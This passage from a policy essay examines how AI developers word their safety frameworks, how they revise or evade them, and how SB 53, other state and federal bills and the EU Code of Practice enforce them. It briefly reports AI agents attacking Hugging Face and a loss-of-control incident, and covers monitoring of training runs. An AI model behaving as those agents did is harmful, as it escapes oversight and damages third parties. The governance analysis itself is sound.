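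Ball's objection applies to outsiders writing the rules. A developer could keep writing its own rules and give up only their interpretation. For example, it could appoint an outside panel to answer written questions within ten working days and publish the answers. It could also commit to following the stricter of two plausible readings until the panel answers. Courts do something similar when they interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. Under that commitment, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards or get an answer from the panel before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company.

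The panel would need the power to reject frivolous questions, or opponents could delay a release by raising one after another. A default in favour of strict readings would give developers another reason to promise less. The panel could settle only what the words mean. In February, it could have said whether autonomy mattered, but deciding whether the model was autonomous would have required technical evidence.

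### Changing a requirement before it applies

Suppose a framework states that the company shall withhold any model that scores 60% or more on a biological test. A new model scores 63% on Tuesday. On Wednesday the company publishes a new version of the framework with a limit of 70%, and on Thursday it releases the model. An auditor who applies the version in force on Thursday will find that the company met the requirement, because the original "shall" applied only until the company changed the limit.

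Developers have said from the start that they would revise their frameworks. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its own as a "living document". Some revisions add protections or correct mistakes, so the number of changes is weak evidence of whether a company is evading its commitments. The timing and direction of the changes, and the reasons for them, are more informative.

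**OpenAI, April 2025.** Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from its tracked risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the new version, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The topic returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory".

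**Anthropic, May 2025.** Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 14 May, narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protecting model weights against "sophisticated insiders", a category that included employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. One practical argument for the change is that a trusted employee is much harder to stop than an outside criminal. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. An auditor who applied the version in force on 22 May would not have considered these insiders.

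Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to apply specified safeguards when a model reached a dangerous capability, or else pause. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Gallagher quotes two of the company's explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

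Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected this. In July 2024 they argued that companies "can and will easily" discard such policies once they become inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher partly agrees with Anthropic's explanation, writing that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. But she concludes that the rules should bind everyone, whereas Anthropic responded by loosening its own.

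Karnofsky's remark also applies to standards language. If a "shall" would force a company to stop work, the company has a strong motive to conclude that the condition triggering it has not been met. Firmer verbs could therefore lead to more disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the company accepts the requirement but denies that it applies.

**OpenAI, August 2026.** After the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI tightened its practices before it changed its framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training, stronger isolation for risky workloads, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a certain capability. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI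 expects them to pause the activity. It estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, and promised to "evolve" the document but gave no date.

These measures go further than the April 2025 text but are harder to audit because they are in a blog post. OpenAI wrote most of them in the present tense, as in "This monitoring is required". If OpenAI switched off the monitoring to save the 20%, an auditor using the framework as the criterion might have no requirement to cite.

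The April 2025 framework also included a statement of intent. OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update" it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before any such update. This would have been a clear nonconformity if the framework had said "shall", but because it said "expect", an auditor can only report that events did not go as planned.

A company can also leave a framework unchanged and write a second one. Gallagher reports that shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. Anyone tracking changes to a company's commitments therefore has to watch for new documents as well as new versions of the old one.

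### Version control, notice and transition

ISO and IEC include the year of publication in a standard's full name, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 identifies the edition. Before a new edition is published, national members normally have twelve weeks to vote and comment on the draft. Organisations then get time to adapt. ISO/IEC 27001:2022 came out in October 2022, and the accreditation bodies gave certified organisations until 31 October 2025 to move to it. During those three years, two companies could hold valid certificates for different editions, and anyone could see which edition each company was using.

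| | ISO and IEC practice | OpenAI's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a version | Year in the standard's full name | Version number and date on the Preparedness Framework |
| Notice of a change | Members vote on a draft before publication | A changelog within 30 days after a material update to the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Transition | A published end date for certificates to the old edition | No general rule for models already in testing |

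A three-year transition would make no sense for frontier AI, but some notice would still be useful if the company treated stricter and looser rules differently. OpenAI was right to tighten its security in August without waiting. But a company that wants to loosen a requirement could publish the new wording 30 days in advance and keep applying the old wording to any model it has already begun to test. In the biological test example, the 60% limit would then still apply to the model that scored 63%.

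A changelog also needs to show how the wording changed. OpenAI's log for version 2 summarises the main changes, so readers have to compare the two documents to find the exact differences. METR (2025) published the November revision of its example framework as a comparison with the previous version, which makes the differences easier to find.

Outside archives can help if a company replaces a page without keeping the old one. ConductAtlas (2026) stores timestamped copies of an OpenAI safety page, each with a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text that changes if the text does. On 19 August it detected a new version of the page, whose featured resources no longer included the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had replaced it with newer material, including its post on pacing development. Two weeks later OpenAI was still classifying Astra under that framework. A company's website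 may therefore be a poor guide to which commitments are in force, and a hash proves only what a page contained.

To establish which text applied on a given day, an auditor needs:

- a complete copy of every version, with a hash or a copy from an independent archive
- the date and time at which each version took effect, which may differ from the date of publication
- a marked comparison with the previous version, the reason for each change and the name of whoever approved it
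- the rule for models that were in training, testing or internal use when the text changed
- every published interpretation, with its date and whether it applies to earlier conduct
- the versions of any other documents that the framework refers to
- the dates on which the company began using the model internally, decided that it had reached a threshold, and released it.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, the text would be version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had only promised to clarify the clause in future versions. The note in the system card would count only as OpenAI's interpretation. The note also came late, because OpenAI drew on its monitoring of internal use in the same report, so its staff must already have been using the model by then.

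The dates of decisions also matter in Astra's case, because OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate standards. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August and announced on 1 September that it now believed Astra was Critical. OpenAI says it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart. If those requirements met the Critical standard, the restart was permissible regardless of when the halt began. If they did not, the audit finding would depend on whether OpenAI had concluded by 28 August that Astra was Critical, which only its internal records would show.

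## What gives a published requirement legal or commercial force

If those records showed that OpenAI had restarted Astra's training in breach of its own framework, an auditor could record a nonconformity, but OpenAI could still continue the training. A "shall" in an ISO or IEC standard has no more force by itself. It needs someone outside the standard to care whether a claim of conformity is true, such as a customer with a contract, a certifier who can withdraw a certificate, or a regulator or court applying a law. Safety frameworks now have some support of this kind, nearly all of it from law.

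### Contracts and certificates

A carmaker can require its suppliers to hold an ISO 9001 certificate and drop any supplier that loses it. A bank buying access to a model could similarly include a clause such as "The supplier shall comply with version 2 of its safety framework for the length of this contract." The developer would then have a contractual duty to the bank to follow a framework it had previously only announced to the public, and publishing version 3 would not change that duty.

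The bank would be an unreliable enforcer, though. It could end the contract after a breach, but it would generally have to prove a loss to win damages, and most of the people a misused model could harm are not the bank's customers. If the service worked well, the bank would have little reason to object to a missed test for biological risks.

People who are not party to a contract can seldom enforce it. Walmart required its foreign suppliers to meet labour standards and reserved the right to inspect their factories. Workers in several countries sued, arguing that Walmart had promised to monitor conditions. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the contracts allowed Walmart to inspect but did not oblige it to. In ISO and IEC terms, the workers had read a permission as a requirement.

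Certificates currently give safety commitments even less force. A certifier can withdraw an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that certificate covers a system for managing AI. No certifier appears to offer a certificate for keeping the promises in a safety framework. The White House accord has no penalty for breaking it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The provisions that matter most for commitments are these:

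- The company "shall write, implement, comply with", and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. A separate ban covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.
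- If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.
- When it releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, and their results.
- A breach can cost up to $1 million, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects but leaves the content to the company. One subject is how the company incorporates national and international standards. A company could cite the ISO and IEC drafting rules and use them to define "shall", "should" and "may" in its framework, but it could also describe a much looser approach. The statute's own wording also leaves room for discretion, since companies must review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate".

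The legal duty is to comply with whatever the company has written, so the company's choice of verb helps determine what that duty is. If a framework sets a limit of 60% on a biological test and the company releases a model that scored 63%, whether it has breached its duty depends partly on the verb used to set the limit.

| Wording for models above the limit | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
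| The company "shall withhold" them | It failed to comply and risks a penalty |
| The company "should withhold" them | No failure on the ISO and IEC definition, though a judge reading ordinary English might disagree |
| The company "may withhold" them | No failure |
| The company "plans to withhold" them | Probably no failure, but telling the public that it had kept to the plan could be a misleading statement |

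SB 53 defines none of these verbs, so a judge would have to interpret them. If a company's framework defined them, the judge would have a reason to use those definitions, and the company would have less room to argue that "will" had only expressed a hope.

The good-faith exception covers statements but not conduct. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a company that sincerely and reasonably misread its own ambiguous clause would have a defence against the charge that it had falsely claimed to be complying. It would have no such defence against the separate charge of failing to comply, though it could still argue that its reading was correct.

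The rule on changes is weaker than it looks, because a company could loosen a limit the day before a release and publish the new wording four weeks later. The statute does not settle whether the published version or the new one binds the company in the meantime. Still, the company must eventually give a public reason for the change, and an implausible reason could itself be misleading.

SB 53 also protects sources of evidence. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. They must not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a violation to the Attorney General. A reviewer with no legal powers would have trouble getting either protection from a framework alone.

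The maximum penalty of $1 million is small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The statute also does not define what counts as a single violation, so a company that skipped the same test on ten models might have committed one violation or ten. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments during the bill's passage cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

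### The first tests of the law

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published to satisfy the law, has four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in every category and assigning it a tier from one to three. But its reports on three releases between June and September, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance.

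An auditor would first ask whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers internally. Not assigning them would seem to break its framework, while assigning them without publishing them would seem to leave required results out of its release reports. OpenAI could argue that the older assessments covered the same risks, but this would be difficult for a category they did not contain. The allegation is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because the commitment requires a number from one to three for each category. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

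The July attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The statute counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to those causing actual harm.

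OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This request weakens the idea that developers always prefer loose rules, though OpenAI made it after its own failure had become public, and it defined that conduct narrowly.

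### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's approach. New York's RAISE Act places an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that legislators first passed the act with an audit requirement, then removed the requirement after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

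Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), under which leading developers must have a third party check every year that they followed their own frameworks. Dunne points out in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) that this is the first such duty in the United States. The law also strengthens employees' channels for internal reports and stops local governments in Illinois from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). To check compliance, the auditor will have to separate the framework's requirements from its recommendations and permissions, and "shall", "should" and "may" would make that easier. But a company that wrote almost no requirements into its framework would be easy to audit and could pass every year.

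The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is meant to address both weak frameworks and failures to follow them. An Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

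The bill adds a second kind of examination for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. An independent verification organisation, licensed by the government, would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. The government would have to revoke the organisation's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This would give these organisations a reason to report problems.

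The bill's test for acceptable risk mitigation would be hard to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. ISO and IEC would not allow such a requirement in a standard because nobody can verify it objectively. Two honest organisations could examine the same model and disagree, and each would have to defend its method when applying for a licence.

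California has begun building something similar. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November 2026 his administration recommended that the state also set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the plan, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the plan.

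| Measure | What it does for commitments | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes companies publish a framework and comply with it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Follows the same model, without an audit | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds a yearly outside audit of compliance | Signed in July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set up verification organisations and an auditor registry | Signed; state agencies have orders to implement them quickly |
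| California's November plan | Would let the state set baseline standards | Recommendations only |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set federal minimum content and require two kinds of review | A bill; Congress has not enacted it |

The state laws could also lose their force. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order threatening to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne credits the order with narrowing or rolling back laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the three frontier AI laws.

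### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

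The safety chapter contains ten commitments, each beginning "Signatories commit to", followed by more detailed measures, mostly in the form "Signatories will". Neither phrase would mark a requirement under the ISO and IEC rules. The ambiguity does little harm here because the Act itself binds providers, stating their duties with "shall". The Code's glossary also defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, judged by best practice, the state of the art or something better. That definition leaves room for argument, but it gives the Commission an outside standard for challenging a company that judged one weak filter appropriate.

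Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can rely on it to show that it meets the Act's duties, though signing does not guarantee a finding of compliance. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate another adequate way of meeting those duties. A signatory also agrees to implement its own framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, so a broken promise could become evidence that it had failed to manage risk as the Act requires.

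The Commission said that in the Code's first year it would regard signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for one violation in California. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

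The difference in design matters more than the difference in size. A developer can reduce its exposure under SB 53 by replacing "shall" with "may" in its framework. In Europe, the developer has a duty to reduce systemic risk whichever verb it uses, and a framework full of "may" could look like a failure to meet that duty.

The AI Act also gives formal standards a role. Once Europe has a harmonised standard for these duties (one written by its standards bodies at the Commission's request), a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the Act on the points the standard covers. A "shall" in that standard would therefore have regulatory backing from the start.

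### Liability for a published promise

A company can also be liable for a promise that no AI law required it to make. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it has used this power against broken privacy promises for decades. A first case usually ends with an order, and a company that breaks the order faces heavy penalties. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating a 2012 order.

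States have similar laws. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company did not follow its own internal policies. If the state wins on this point, a reassuring sentence in a blog post could create as much liability as a requirement in a framework.

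The case also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence. The Attorney General's office had served another subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

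Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalty, but private groups are using other laws. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued five frontier developers under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive practices law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That suit concerns ChatGPT's safety for the public, not a safety framework, but one of its ten counts is fraudulent misrepresentation.

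In securities cases, courts have decided which corporate promises are specific enough for investors to sue over. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive, who had publicly promoted the company's code of conduct, resigned over violations of it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them because such a code is aspirational, meaning that it describes how staff ought to behave without assuring investors that they always do.

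BP's investors got further in court after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. BP had said its new safety management system covered its operations, but the system did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal court in Texas allowed claims about the system's scope to proceed. Investors could check BP's description against the facts, which they could not do with a general commitment to safety.

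US securities law also protects forward-looking statements, including management's plans, if the company labels them as such and warns of what could make them wrong. "We plan to test every model" could qualify, but "We test every model" could not, because it is a claim about the present. If that claim were false, an investor suing over it would still have to prove that it was material, that the company knew or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the investor lost money because of it.

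A company can face legal risk for ignoring a recommendation, even when a standard doesn't require it to follow one. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, discussed this risk in KANBrief (2015). Users of a standard can ignore the recommendations in an informative annex and still comply, but if someone later brings a claim, judges and contract partners could decide that the user knew of the advice and should have followed it. KAN therefore wants committees to decide whether they need a requirement and, if not, to consider leaving the provision out.

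A developer could face the same reasoning after an accident. If its framework recommended an outside test and it had skipped that test without recording a reason, a lawyer for the victims would quote the recommendation as evidence of what a careful company would do. If the developer had a good reason for skipping the test, a "comply or explain" notice would help it show that it had considered the advice.

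### The incentive to write fewer requirements

A precise commitment is useful to both auditors and plaintiffs because evidence can show that the company broke it. If "shall" creates a duty under SB 53 and "may" does not, a company's lawyers have a good reason to recommend "may", and a convention that gives the verbs fixed meanings makes that choice easier. The public could end up with frameworks that are clearer but require less of companies.

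The threat of liability can delay disclosure, as it did at Nike. In 2002 California's Supreme Court decided that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, which exposed the company to the state's false advertising laws. Nike then withheld its next corporate responsibility report, citing the case. It settled in 2003 and published a new report in 2005.

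The evidence from safety frameworks is less clear. xAI's switch from "would" to "may" came before SB 53 became law, so the law's duties cannot explain it, although xAI may have anticipated them. The separate documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators fit the theory that companies limit what they can be liable for. But a company might also write one because several governments ask for the same things. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one such framework as expressly designed to align with the three state laws.

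SB 53's penalty is probably too small by itself to make companies weaken their frameworks much. Suppose a framework contains 20 requirements and the company has a 5% chance of breaching each one in a year. Even if every breach drew the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected cost would be $1 million a year (20 × 0.05 × $1 million). Lawsuits, bad publicity and orders to stop work are more likely to worry the company. A higher penalty would discourage the company from writing requirements as well as from breaching them.

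Setting minimum content by law is the most direct remedy, because a company cannot soften a duty that someone else has written. Europe provides some evidence that this works. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the European Code requires signatories to assess. All four appear as categories in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The missing tiers show that this success is limited, since a rule about what a framework contains cannot ensure that the company uses it.

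Minimum rules also have to pass the legislature, where companies can argue against them and provisions can be dropped, as New York's audit clause was. Once a minimum is in force, companies may promise nothing beyond it. Singer and colleagues make a reasonable case for SB 53's looser design as a first law, but it depends on companies writing frameworks definite enough to produce evidence.

Common standards would reduce the competitive pressure on developers to weaken their commitments. A company that alone writes "shall pause" puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. If all developers have to follow the same standard, none gains by softening its own wording, and they can share the work of defining a good test. A committee of developers might still agree on undemanding requirements, so regulators, independent researchers and customers would need enough votes to prevent that.

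A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, would make firm wording less risky. Congress created one for forward-looking statements in 1995, partly because companies were afraid to publish forecasts. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts in the year after the change. That is encouraging, but a promise about catastrophic risk may take longer to prove right or wrong than a sales forecast, which does so within months.

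Early versions of SB 813 offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a verification organisation had certified their models. Such a broad defence could protect a company whose certifier had been careless. A narrower one could cover only requirements that go beyond the legal minimum. The state could waive the penalty for a developer's first breach of these requirements if the developer reported it within ten days and corrected it. False statements about the breach would remain punishable. A developer could then promise an extra outside test without taking on more legal risk than a rival that promised nothing.
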